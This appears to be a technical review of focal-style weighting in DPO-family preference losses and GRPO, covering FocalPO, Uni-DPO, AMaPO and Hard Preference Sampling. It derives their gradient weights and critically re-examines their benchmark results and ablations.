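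The gradients tell the two versions apart more clearly. Differentiating −p^γ log p with respect to p gives

−p^(γ−1) (1 + γ log p)

Multiplying by p(1−p) and reversing the sign gives FocalPO's gradient weight:

(1−p) p^γ (1 + γ log p)

The weight for the (1−p)^(−γ) version comes from putting −γ in place of γ in the focal formula. With γ = 0.05, the three weights are:

| Preference probability p | Ordinary DPO | With (1−p)^(−γ) | FocalPO, with p^γ | FocalPO ÷ ordinary |
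|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

FocalPO gives hard pairs less weight because it replaces the factor (1−p)^(−γ), which is the literal reversal of focal loss. That factor would have slightly raised the weight of easy pairs and left hard pairs almost unchanged. Its replacement lowers the weight of hard pairs and barely affects easy ones.

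### How much the weighting changes

FocalPO's weight peaks at about 0.71, near p = 0.1, so moderately misranked pairs still get the most weight and only extremely misranked ones lose much of theirs. The abstract describes the method as down-weighting misranked pairs and prioritising those the model "can already rank correctly". The first claim is accurate, but the second is true only in comparison with DPO, because FocalPO still gives every correctly ranked pair less weight than a tie.

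In the earlier example of three pairs at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.1, FocalPO lowers the misranked pair's share of the total gradient weight only from 75% to 71%.

Most pairs may not reach the range where the factor matters. For Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.01, so the margin is only a hundredth of the change in log-probabilities. A pair starts at p = 0.5, and to fall to p = 0.1, its rejected response would have to gain about 220 units of log-probability relative to the chosen one. For responses of 200 tokens, that is more than one unit per token. A shift of 85 units, which is already large, takes p only to 0.3 or 0.7. DPO gives a pair at p = 0.3 2.3 times the weight of a pair at p = 0.7, and FocalPO lowers that ratio to 2.1.

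The factor also changes the margin at which training settles. Under the balance condition derived earlier, for a pair that many people have rated, the original focal loss makes this margin smaller than DPO's, while FocalPO makes it larger. If 90% of raters prefer the chosen response, the best margin rises from 2.20 under DPO to 2.45 under FocalPO, and p rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The margin grows by 11% to 12% whether the preference is weak or strong. In this idealised case, FocalPO with β = 0.01 would therefore settle close to where DPO settles with β = 0.009.

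That makes a tuned β an obvious control. *SimPO* (2024), a paper on a competing method, found that a smaller β can improve DPO's AlpacaEval 2 results with Mistral-7B, although the model then drifts further from the reference model. But a cut of one tenth would probably not change a benchmark score by several points. If FocalPO's gains are that large, either real training differs greatly from the idealised case or something other than the factor contributed to them.

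### Two meanings of "misranked"

Chen and colleagues, whose finding motivates FocalPO, judged rankings by the model's current probabilities, but the p in FocalPO's formula measures how those probabilities have changed since training began.

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 units of log-probability in one pair and the chosen response by 20 in another. Chen and colleagues would call the first pair misranked and the second correct, but both start DPO at p = 0.5, so FocalPO gives them the same weight. If training then moves both pairs 10 units towards the chosen response, p is about 0.52 for each and the weights are still equal, even though the model still favours the rejected response in the first pair.

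FocalPO therefore can't withhold gradient from the pairs that Chen and colleagues found hard to correct unless training first moves those pairs in the wrong direction. A weighting factor based on the reference model's ranking would match FocalPO's motivation more closely.

FocalPO reduces the influence of pairs on which training has moved the model against the label. Wrong labels could produce that pattern, since a model that learns from mostly correct labels tends to move against the exceptions. A better argument for the method than the one its developers lead with is therefore that p^γ acts as a mild robust loss. If the training code treats the factor as a constant, the gradient weight is (1−p)p^γ, the same as for the tempered logarithm in the Skywork reward-model comparison with its parameter t set to 0.95. The Skywork developers used a negative t, which corresponds to an exponent above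 1, more than twenty times FocalPO's, and their reward model lost four points on hard comparisons. FocalPO's much smaller exponent should carry less of that risk, but it also offers less protection against bad labels.

### Why γ has to stay small

FocalPO can't be made much stronger without a side effect. The term 1 + γ log p becomes negative when p is below

p = e^(−1/γ)

Below that threshold, the gradient changes sign, so training lowers p further and teaches the model to prefer the rejected response. The threshold is about two in a billion at γ = 0.05, so no realistic pair reaches it, but it rises to 0.37 at γ = 1.

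With γ = 1, FocalPO's loss is −p log p, which is 0.35 at p = 0.5, reaches its maximum of 0.37 at p = 0.37, and falls to 0.23 at p = 0.1 and 0.05 at p = 0.01. Once p is below the value where the loss peaks, a model can therefore reduce the loss on a misranked pair by ranking it even more wrongly. This might be useful if the pair's label is reversed, and Cho and colleagues' method does reverse labels, but only after checking them against a calibrated margin. FocalPO with a large γ would push the model toward the reversed ranking on any pair whose p fell below that value.

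This limits how well the method can achieve its stated aim. γ would have to be about 0.42, more than eight times the published value, for the weight to peak at a tie instead of among the misranked pairs. The gradient would then have the wrong sign on every pair with p below about 0.09.

If the factor is treated as a constant during differentiation, the weight becomes (1−p)p^γ, which is never negative. With γ = 1, it is p(1−p), which peaks at a tie (p = 1/2) and falls symmetrically on both sides. Developers can safely use this version to strongly favor pairs the model is able to learn, but only weakly favor them if the factor is differentiated too.

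### Results against DPO and SimPO

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B on a dataset built by SimPO's developers, who had that model write several responses to UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with the reward model ArmoRM. They trained each model for one pass through its data, with 128 pairs per batch.

SimPO, the strongest baseline, drops DPO's reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. It then subtracts a fixed target from the margin before computing the loss, so a pair keeps a substantial gradient until its margin exceeds the target. On Llama, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.2% for DPO, 53.7% for SimPO and 54.7% for FocalPO. FocalPO's one-point lead over SimPO is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points that *SimPO*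 reports for earlier Llama models on this benchmark, but its 6.5-point lead over DPO is harder to attribute to chance.

The gap between the two baselines comes entirely from the length correction. DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and the correction raises the score for shorter answers. A difference of five or six points in the corrected win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge preferred one model's answers more often.

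Results on Arena-Hard are less favourable to FocalPO. Liu and colleagues report that it beats DPO there too, with a score of 34.6% on Llama. But *SimPO* reports 35.2% for DPO and 36.5% for SimPO with the same model and training data, which would put FocalPO last of the three. Differences in how the two groups ran the benchmark might explain this, so neither ranking is certain.

Liu and colleagues also ran six tests of general ability, covering commonsense reasoning, science questions (ARC), truthfulness, school mathematics (GSM8K) and broad knowledge (MMLU). Their printed averages are about four points higher than the averages calculated from the six scores, so the table's last column gives the recalculated ones.

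| Starting model | Method | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before preference training | 54.9 | 43.0 | 38.8 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 58.3 | 53.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 59.8 | 50.8 | 31.5 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Mistral-7B | FocalPO | 61.4 | 55.0 | 33.0 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before preference training | 58.3 | 51.7 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 64.3 |
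| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 75.4 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 64.2 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | FocalPO | 63.0 | 59.7 | 72.6 | 66.1 | 65.8 |

With Mistral, FocalPO beat DPO on all six tests, although training with either method lowered the model's mathematics score. With Llama, FocalPO had a slightly higher average than DPO but a lower one than SimPO, and it scored 2.8 points below DPO on mathematics.

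The paper also gives one example of the two models' answers to the same question, how long it would take to walk around the world. The DPO model answered 335 days, based on walking without a break. The FocalPO model answered 1,002 days, based on walking eight hours a day. The second assumption is more sensible, but one selected example can't show that the weighting caused the difference.

### Downloaded baselines

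The Mistral comparison between FocalPO and DPO is the cleaner one because Liu and colleagues trained both versions themselves, with the same β, batch size and learning rate, taken from the published Zephyr recipe. FocalPO's consistent lead on the six general tests comes from this comparison, which makes it some of the better evidence for the method. It is still surprising that such a small change in the gradient raised every score, and repeated runs would show whether it does so reliably. In one version of the paper, they report choosing between γ values of 0.05 and 0.07 for Mistral and settling on 0.07. In another, they fix γ at 0.05 for both models.

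The Llama baselines are all checkpoints that other groups released, and their AlpacaEval 2 scores are identical to those in *SimPO*. The training data were the same, which removes one confound, and *SimPO* reports that every baseline was tuned thoroughly. But Liu and colleagues trained FocalPO with their own code and chose its learning rate from four values, so the Llama result compares training pipelines as well as losses.

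Changing the learning rate alone can shift the win rate by more than the 6.5 points between FocalPO and DPO. When SimPO's developers retrained Llama at three learning rates, the length-controlled win rate was 38.8% at 4×10⁻⁷, 44.6% at 5×10⁻⁷ and 53.7% at 10⁻⁶. The model trained at 10⁻⁶ is the released checkpoint, and its higher win rate came with a fall from 78.5% to 57.4% on a zero-shot mathematics test. FocalPO compares well with SimPO here, because it reached a similar win rate at a lower learning rate, 6×10⁻⁷, and kept more of the model's mathematical ability. Its gap with DPO remains unexplained, since nobody ran ordinary DPO in the same code with the same search.

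SimPO's developers first labelled the Llama data with PairRM, an older ranking model. Switching to ArmoRM raised DPO's win rate from 40.3% to 48.2%, slightly more than the further gain that FocalPO reports.

### What SimPO implies about the hypothesis

Liu and colleagues suggest that other successful variants of DPO work for a related reason. They argue that methods that subtract a target from the margin implicitly reduce the high weight on misranked pairs. This is reasonable for relative weights but wrong for absolute ones. If the target is g, the gradient weight is 1 − σ(m − g), which is higher than the ordinary weight for every pair. But the weights are also closer together. With g = 3, the value SimPO's developers used for the ArmoRM-labelled Llama data, a pair with a margin of −2.2 has a weight of 0.99 and a pair with a margin of 2.2 has a weight of 0.69. The ratio is 1.4, compared with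 9 under the ordinary loss and 7.2 under FocalPO.

So SimPO flattens the weighting far more than FocalPO does, and its ablations indirectly test whether flattening helps. Setting the target to zero lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% when training started from Mistral's base version, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% when it started from the instruction-tuned version. Adding a target to DPO barely changed the win rate for the base version (15.1% to 15.2%) and lowered it for the instruction-tuned one (26.8% to 23.0%).

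The DPO result counts against the idea that ordinary DPO suffers mainly from giving misranked pairs too much weight, though not conclusively, because a target also pushes all the learned margins outward, which FocalPO does much less. *SimPO* offers another explanation, which is that the reference model already gives DPO a different implicit target for each pair, so a fixed target adds little.

### The test of direction

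Whether easy or hard pairs deserve the extra weight is the central question about FocalPO, and Liu and colleagues compared the two directions. For the version that favours hard pairs they set γ to 1, and for the version that favours easy pairs they set it to 0.05. The two settings differ enormously in strength:

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs favoured, (1−p)^γ with γ = 1 | 1.02 | 0.019 | 52 |
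| Hard pairs favoured, (1−p)^γ with γ = 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.093 | 9.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Easy pairs favoured, p^γ with γ = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.099 | 7.2 |

The hard-pair version multiplies the ordinary ratio by almost six, while FocalPO reduces it by a fifth. If the hard-pair version scores worse, the cause could therefore be that it favours hard pairs, or only that it changes the loss much more. The second row of the table shows a matched setting. It is so close to ordinary DPO that a benchmark might not detect the difference, which is a reason to doubt that the direction of the weighting explains much at γ = 0.05.

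Matching the two versions at the stronger setting, γ = 1, wouldn't work with FocalPO's own formula, because the gradient would push the wrong way on every pair with p below 0.37. It would work if the code treated both weighting factors as constants. The weights would then be (1−p)² for the hard-pair version and p(1−p) for the easy-pair version, and a difference in their results would give some evidence about whether to favor hard or easy pairs.

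The comparison also changes the effective β. In the idealised case, the original factor at γ = 1 shrinks margins by a factor of 1.8, as raising β by 80% would, while FocalPO's factor has the same effect as lowering β by 10%. Since a smaller β can help DPO with Mistral, the hard-pair version may have been at a disadvantage unrelated to the difficulty of the pairs. Retuning β for each version would remove this disadvantage.

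### DynamicFocalPO

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynamicFocalPO* that a fixed factor is a poor choice because what a model can learn changes during training. Their method starts like FocalPO, concentrating on correctly ranked pairs, and gradually brings in harder ones. This follows curriculum learning, the practice of ordering training material from easy to hard. They report better results than both DPO and FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with the same two base models.

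They attribute two effects to the schedule. The first is selective gradient suppression, meaning that misranked pairs influence the model's updates less while the schedule emphasises easy pairs. The second is adaptive entropy regularisation, a pressure that changes during training and affects how concentrated the model's predictions are. This pressure could come from p^γ in FocalPO's formula, which favours larger margins and more confident preferences. Lowering γ would relax it along with the emphasis on easy pairs.

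Every pair starts DPO training at p = 0.5, so early in any such schedule, a factor based on p can only shrink all the gradients equally. With FocalPO's formula, this reduction is 7% for γ = 0.05 and 54% for γ = 0.5. A schedule that starts with strong weighting could therefore act partly as a slower warm-up of the learning rate, although optimisers such as Adam, which divide updates by the recent size of the gradients, would cancel some of this effect. Ordinary DPO with a longer warm-up would be a useful control.

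The late part of the schedule is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which performance dropped once an easy-to-hard order reached the hardest pairs. Based on that result, a schedule that brings those pairs back should lose some of its earlier gains. Zhou and colleagues may avoid this because they change the pairs' influence gradually instead of saving the hardest ones for the end, so the model never trains on a long run of difficult or mislabelled data.

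The schedule makes sense if the remaining pairs are subtle but correctly labelled, because a model that has learned the clear cases should be better able to use them. If their labels are wrong, the order should be reversed, because the schedule restores a pair's weight just when a very low p has become a sign that the label may be wrong. Running the schedule in reverse on data with known label errors would distinguish these cases.

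If a schedule for γ beats FocalPO, it also needs to be compared with other fixed values of γ. Liu and colleagues considered only 0.05 and 0.07, which produce nearly the same weights. A schedule that covers a wider range might do better because it spends time at a more suitable value, regardless of the order in which it goes through them.

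## Which methods give misranked pairs more weight in direct preference optimisation?

FocalPO gives misranked pairs less weight because DPO seldom corrects them. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same failure. They argue that DPO updates the model too weakly on misranked pairs and needlessly on pairs it already ranks correctly. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, also give hard pairs more weight, using a modified focal factor. Both methods beat ordinary DPO on chat benchmarks, but their ablations give only mixed evidence that the extra weight on hard pairs causes the improvement.

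### How DPO can neglect misranked pairs

Deng and colleagues treat the reference model's preference as a target that DPO sets for each pair. In the previous section's two pairs, the reference model favours the chosen response by 20 units of log-probability in the first and the rejected response by 20 in the second. With β = 0.1, once training has moved both pairs 20 units towards the chosen response, each has a gradient weight of 0.12, even though the trained model favours the chosen response by 40 units in the first pair and has only reached a tie in the second.

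They call the wasted effort on the correctly ranked pair overfitting and the weak correction of the misranked pair underfitting. In their analysis, SimPO's fixed target solves only the underfitting, because it also keeps the gradient large on correctly ranked pairs. *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in models that handle images and text, and attributes spikes in the gradient to "easy negatives".

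An ordinary focal factor depends only on DPO's p, so it gives these two pairs the same weight. To give misranked pairs more weight, a method has to use the model's current ranking instead.

### Uni-DPO's two weights

Peng and colleagues first tried the standard factor, (1−p)^γ, with DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B this way, the size of the gradient spiked repeatedly. Their final loss for a pair is

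−w_quality × w_performance × log p

plus a small extra term. Here p is DPO's preference probability, computed from average log-probabilities per token instead of totals.

The quality weight depends on the scores S that an outside judge gives the two responses:

w_quality = σ(0.7 × (S_chosen − S_rejected))

The performance weight is a focal factor with a different probability inside it:

w_performance = (1−q)^γ, where q = σ(a − τ)

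The quantity a is β times the chosen response's current advantage over the rejected one in average log-probability per token, calculated without the reference model. The constant τ is the advantage the model must reach before q exceeds one half. Peng and colleagues set γ to 3, and for the base version of Llama-3-8B they set β to 2 and τ to 0.8.

If q equalled p, the performance weight would turn the loss into ordinary focal loss. Because the two differ, the gradient weight (before the quality weight) becomes

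(1−q)^γ [ (1−p) − γ q log p ]

The published pseudocode does not treat the factor as a constant, so the second term applies. The table compares the weights for four pairs with the Llama settings.

| Pair | p | a | Ordinary weight | Focal weight (γ = 3) | Uni-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, model favours chosen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Start of training, model favours rejected | 0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
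| Later, model still favours rejected | 0.9 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| Later, model favours chosen | 0.9 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Uni-DPO distinguishes misranked pairs from correctly ranked ones from the first training step, when an ordinary focal factor can't. It also keeps giving weight to a pair that has improved but is still misranked, though no more than DPO does. It therefore reduces training on pairs that don't need it more than it strengthens the correction of misranked ones.

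Peng and colleagues report that their version trained smoothly. They credit the fixed threshold, which stops an extreme preference in the reference model from dominating the weight. But they introduced per-token scores at the same time, and those could have stabilised training even if the factor had stayed the same.

### Can the quality weight catch bad labels?

Focal weighting's main danger is that it amplifies wrong or arbitrary labels, and the quality weight should protect against this. It only reduces the weight of pairs with similar scores, although Peng and colleagues describe it as filtering out noisy and uncertain pairs. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0.5, and score gaps of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94, so an ambiguous pair keeps at least half the weight of the clearest pair.

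The performance weight can outweigh that. At the start of training, a pair with equal scores that the model misranks (a = −1) has a combined weight of 0.25, while a pair with a score gap of 4 that it ranks correctly (a = 1) has a combined weight of 0.14. The first pair therefore has more influence, even though its label is arbitrary.

The quality weight falls below 0.5 only when the judge scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. This can't happen when the same scores decide the labels, as in most of the chat experiments. Independent scores would protect much better against misranked pairs, because a score gap of −4 gives a weight of only 0.06. The multimodal experiment comes closer to this, since people supplied the preferences and a reward model scored the responses with the help of human critiques. Uni-DPO beat DPO and SimPO on all ten of its benchmarks, but the experiment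 did not isolate the effect of the quality weight.

The two weights measure different things. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's score gap and a trained Qwen2.5-7B model's margin was only 0.08. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that rating gaps are a poor substitute for how difficult a pair is for the model.

### What each weight adds

The next table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate followed by the Arena-Hard score, both in per cent.

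| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 15.5 / 15.9 | 19.4 / 23.4 | 23.8 / 23.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 43.7 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 | 47.2 / 37.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | – | 53.2 / 59.1 | 54.7 / 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 20.9 / 39.5 | 25.8 / 43.5 |

Peng and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version of Uni-DPO | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned |
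|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23.8 / 23.9 | 47.2 / 37.3 |
| Without quality weight | 19.7 / 22.8 | 44.7 / 36.1 |
| Without performance weight | 22.1 / 21.4 | 44.2 / 37.0 |
| Without the extra term | 22.4 / 23.3 | 46.2 / 37.6 |
| Without per-token scores | 5.2 / 2.7 | 47.0 / 38.4 |

Uni-DPO's performance weight, the focal part, added 1.7 points on AlpacaEval for the base model, about a fifth of Uni-DPO's lead over DPO. For the instruction-tuned model, it added 3.0 points on AlpacaEval, which was most of a smaller lead, but only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. Standard errors on AlpacaEval were about 1.4 to 1.8 points, and the published settings list a single random seed, so the contribution is probably positive but its size is uncertain. The quality weight, which gives clear pairs more weight, added at least as much as the performance weight in two of the four comparisons.

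Per-token scores made the biggest difference. Without them, the base model did slightly worse than before preference training. Part of that drop could be due to β, which multiplies an average when scores are per-token and a sum over perhaps hundreds of tokens when they aren't. However, the instruction-tuned model did just as well without per-token scores.

The extra term raises the probability of a chosen response if its score is high enough and the model gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. This counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. The term had only a small effect on the chat scores.

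Peng and colleagues also present loss curves as evidence that the performance weight reduces overfitting. A Qwen2.5-7B model's loss on held-out pairs fell and then rose with only the quality weight, but kept falling with both weights. But the performance weight shrinks gradients as pairs become easy, so the model may just have been learning more slowly late in the run.

The mathematics experiments are a better setting for hard-pair weighting because their labels are more reliable. Peng and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem, checked them against the known answers and dropped problems with no correct solution. They also required the correct solution to have a higher reward-model score than the wrong one. Over eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 51.6% with DPO, 53.7% with SimPO and 56.8% with Uni-DPO. Uni-DPO's lead over SimPO is 3.1 points, of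 which 1.25 come from solving four more problems on one 40-problem contest. The focal factor's share of the gain is unknown, because the extra term was 200 times stronger than in the chat runs and the ablation of the two weights covered only chat models.

### AMaPO's moving target

AMaPO changes the target that a pair must reach instead of multiplying its loss. It starts from SimPO's per-token scores, so a is again β times the chosen response's current advantage per token. For each batch, Deng and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of a. They then measure how far a pair falls below the mean:

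d = max(μ × (μ − a) / s, 0)

The target T is β·e^d when d is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is −log σ(a − T), with T treated as a constant, so the gradient weight is 1 − σ(a − T).

With β = 3, which worked best for the base version of Llama-3-8B, and a batch with μ = 0.5 and s = 1, the weights are:

| Current advantage a | AMaPO target T | No target | Fixed target of 3, as in SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
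| −1 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Compared with a fixed target, AMaPO barely changes the weight of misranked pairs, which was already close to its maximum. It mostly lowers the weight of easy pairs. The weight also jumps at the batch mean, because e^0 is 1 and so the smallest nonzero target is β. In effect, the method applies the target only to pairs below the mean, some of which, such as the one at 0.4, are already correctly ranked.

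The formula also works only if the mean, μ, is positive. If the model favours the rejected responses on average, μ is negative and multiplying by it reverses the rule, so pairs above the mean get a target and the worst pairs get none. This could happen early in training, before the model has learned the preferences.

### AMaPO's results

The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, followed by the average accuracy on RM-Bench, the test of subtle errors and style.

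| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 / 55.8 | 21.5 / 56.5 | 17.2 / 58.4 | 24.3 / 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 / 53.2 | 32.1 / 54.9 | 34.2 / 55.2 | 34.5 / 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 / 54.6 | 22.0 / 56.9 | 21.7 / 58.2 | 26.4 / 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 / 53.4 | 44.7 / 55.7 | 46.6 / 55.0 | 46.1 / 56.5 |

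AMaPO beat DPO and SimPO in every row, but its gains in ranking accuracy over SimPO were only 0.6 to 1.7 points. On RM-Bench's hard subset, it scored between 16% and 25%, far below chance. With three of the four starting models, it scored lower than DPO on the easy subset, the same trade-off that Skywork's reward models showed.

α-DPO is an informative baseline because its target moves the other way. As Deng and colleagues write its loss, the target is a constant plus α times the normalised DPO margin. For a positive α, that gives extra weight to pairs that training has already moved towards the label. α-DPO nevertheless matched AMaPO on AlpacaEval with both instruction-tuned models, and its RM-Bench scores were close throughout. AMaPO was well ahead on AlpacaEval only with the base models, by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

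On held-out UltraFeedback pairs from the training distribution, AMaPO's ranking accuracy was between 0.8 points lower and 1.5 points higher than SimPO's. When the responses came from a different distribution, AMaPO's accuracy was 5 to 8 points higher with Mistral but less than one point higher with Llama. DPO did much worse than either method on most of these tests, partly because the tests measure the model's current ranking, which SimPO and AMaPO optimise directly and DPO does not. None of the tests tracked the pairs that were misranked before training, so they don't show how many of those pairs AMaPO corrected.

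The ablation results are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. One variant gave correctly ranked pairs a target too, which should have caused the overfitting that AMaPO is meant to prevent. This cut the AlpacaEval win rate of the base version of Llama-3-8B from 26.3% to 22.3%, but raised that of the instruction-tuned version from 46.1% to 48.6%, the best result in the ablation. The instruction-tuned model's score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Removing both the normalisation and the exponential also helped the instruction-tuned model on AlpacaEval and hurt the base model. Deng and colleagues conclude that every component is necessary, but on AlpacaEval that holds only for the base model.

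### Hard Preference Sampling

Hard Preference Sampling, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, developed to make models reject harmful answers, works with many responses to each prompt. One is the preferred response, and the method decides which of the others to train against. An outside reward model gives each rejected response y a score r̂(y), and the method samples one with probability

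q(y) = e^(γ r̂(y)) / (sum of e^(γ r̂) over all rejected responses)

A rejected response that scores nearly as high as the preferred one counts as hard. If three rejected responses score 2, 1 and 0, then with γ = 5 the method picks the first 99% of the time. With γ = −5 it picks the last 99% of the time. The loss is

−log [ e^(r(c)) / (e^(r(c)) + N × average of e^(r(y)) under q) ]

where r is the model's own DPO score, c is the preferred response and N is the number of rejected responses.

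This method differs from focal weighting in two ways. It changes which rejected response is used for each prompt, whereas focal weighting changes how much weight the prompt gets according to the model's error. It also starts with easy examples, because Zou and colleagues raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so any benefit could come from the easy-to-hard order as well as from the hard responses.

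The paper's first theoretical result compares its method with the Plackett–Luce loss, which learns a full ranking of n responses. With m prompts, the upper bound on the distance from the ideal parameters is proportional to n/√m for the paper's loss and n²/√m for Plackett–Luce. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a better model, and neither bound applies to DPO on ordinary pairs. The paper also proves that, as γ and the number of responses grow without limit, its loss favours the largest possible gap between the preferred response and the highest-scoring rejected one. This proof assumes that the outside reward model and the trained model give the same rejected response the highest score.

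Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt and fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model. On Anthropic's human preference data, the average log-probability margin rose from 0.35 with ordinary DPO to 2.72 with their method, but the score from a separate reward model barely changed (0.431 and 0.430). On a safety dataset, the margin was negative with both methods (−5.44 and −5.36), and the reward score fell slightly.

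The paper interprets a larger margin as fewer harmful answers, but a loss can widen the margin without changing what the model writes. This loss may do so directly, because with a single sampled response it reduces to −log σ(r(c) − r(y) − log N), which adds a target margin of about 4.6 when N is 99. A later version of the formula in the paper appears to drop the N, so it isn't clear whether the runs included this target. The margin did grow with the number of responses, from 0.60 with five to 2.72 with 100, as it should if the target was included.

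Direct comparisons of the answers were more favourable to the method. On the Anthropic data, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the method's answer better in 59% of comparisons and DPO's better in 14%. On 30 prompts, human raters gave the method's answers an average score of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO's 3.82.

### Why the recommendations differ

| Method | Treatment of hard examples | Measure of difficulty | Per-token scores | Check on labels |
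|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPO | Slightly less weight | DPO's p | No | None |
| Selective DPO | Removes them | Loss under models that did not train on the pair | No | None |
| Uni-DPO | More weight | Current ranking | Yes | Mild quality weight; verified answers in mathematics |
| AMaPO | More weight | Current ranking relative to the batch | Yes | None |
| Hard Preference Sampling | Samples them more often late in training | Outside reward score | No | Reward-model scores |

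The source of the data explains little of the disagreement, since all of these methods except Hard Preference Sampling were tested on UltraFeedback prompts with Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B or both. Label filtering doesn't explain it either, at least in chat, because AMaPO has no filter and Uni-DPO's filter is weak. Filtering could explain why favouring hard pairs worked in mathematics.

The definition of "hard" matters more. Training may move a pair that the reference model ranked wrongly partway towards the label, so that DPO's p is 0.7 but the model still favours the rejected response. AMaPO would give this pair nearly full weight if it were below the batch mean, and FocalPO would leave it with 96% of its ordinary weight. The two recommendations conflict mainly over pairs that training has moved against the label, which are the pairs most likely to be mislabelled.

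Length is another plausible cause. When the loss uses total log-probabilities, long responses can produce extreme margins, and Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs tended to have longer responses. Some of the pairs that hurt plain DPO may therefore be harmless when the loss averages log-probabilities per token. Uni-DPO's base model collapsed without per-token scores, which fits this explanation, but the result for its instruction-tuned model does not.

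The methods also differ greatly in how strongly they weight pairs. At its published setting, FocalPO's weighting is only slightly flatter than DPO's, not the reverse of AMaPO's. Deng and colleagues overstate the contrast in their appendix. They write that FocalPO's gradient weight rises with p whenever p is above e^(−1/γ), but at γ = 0.05 the weight peaks near p = 0.1 and falls as p increases further.

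Differences in β could favour either method in a comparison. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on how informative the pairs are, and they adjust it for each batch. A weighting that changes which pairs dominate training may therefore need a different β from the baseline.

Deng and colleagues analyse FocalPO but do not include it in their benchmark tables, and Peng and colleagues compare Uni-DPO mainly with DPO and SimPO. The matched test of weighting direction suggested for FocalPO would also work in Uni-DPO's code, with q^γ in place of (1−q)^γ. Running it with and without per-token scores would show whether the direction matters after controlling for length.

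## What does focal weighting do in reinforcement learning with sampled groups?

In GRPO, a focal factor acts on whole prompts instead of preference pairs. The model answers each prompt several times, and the factor shrinks the update when most of the answers are correct. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models trained to solve mathematics problems. The factor mainly raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts, and on average it raised single-attempt accuracy slightly.

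Unlike the ordinary preference loss, GRPO doesn't favour hard examples over easy ones before the focal factor is added. With the factor at F-GRPO's usual setting of γ = 0.5, a prompt with a 10% success rate ideally gets three times the weight of one with a 90% success rate, still well below the ninefold ratio in ordinary preference training.

### Success rate as a measure of difficulty

Let μ be a prompt's true success rate, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. The training code can only estimate μ from the share of correct answers among N samples. This estimate needs no extra sampling, but it is noisy when N = 8. If μ is 0.5, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, and the model gets two or fewer answers right 14% of the time and six or more right another 14% of the time. The same prompt can therefore look hard in one group of samples and easy in the next.

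For hard prompts, the bigger problem is that a group often contains no correct answer. This happens 43% of the time at μ = 0.1 and 66% of the time at μ = 0.05. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, and no weighting factor can create one.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, study models that answer questions about images. They measure difficulty by the image's visual complexity and the model's confidence in its own answers, rather than by the success count. Prompts of similar difficulty share one standard deviation for normalising rewards, so a group with seven right answers out of eight can't inflate its own advantages. They add the resulting advantages to the ordinary GRPO ones, which reduces the original distortion but doesn't remove it.

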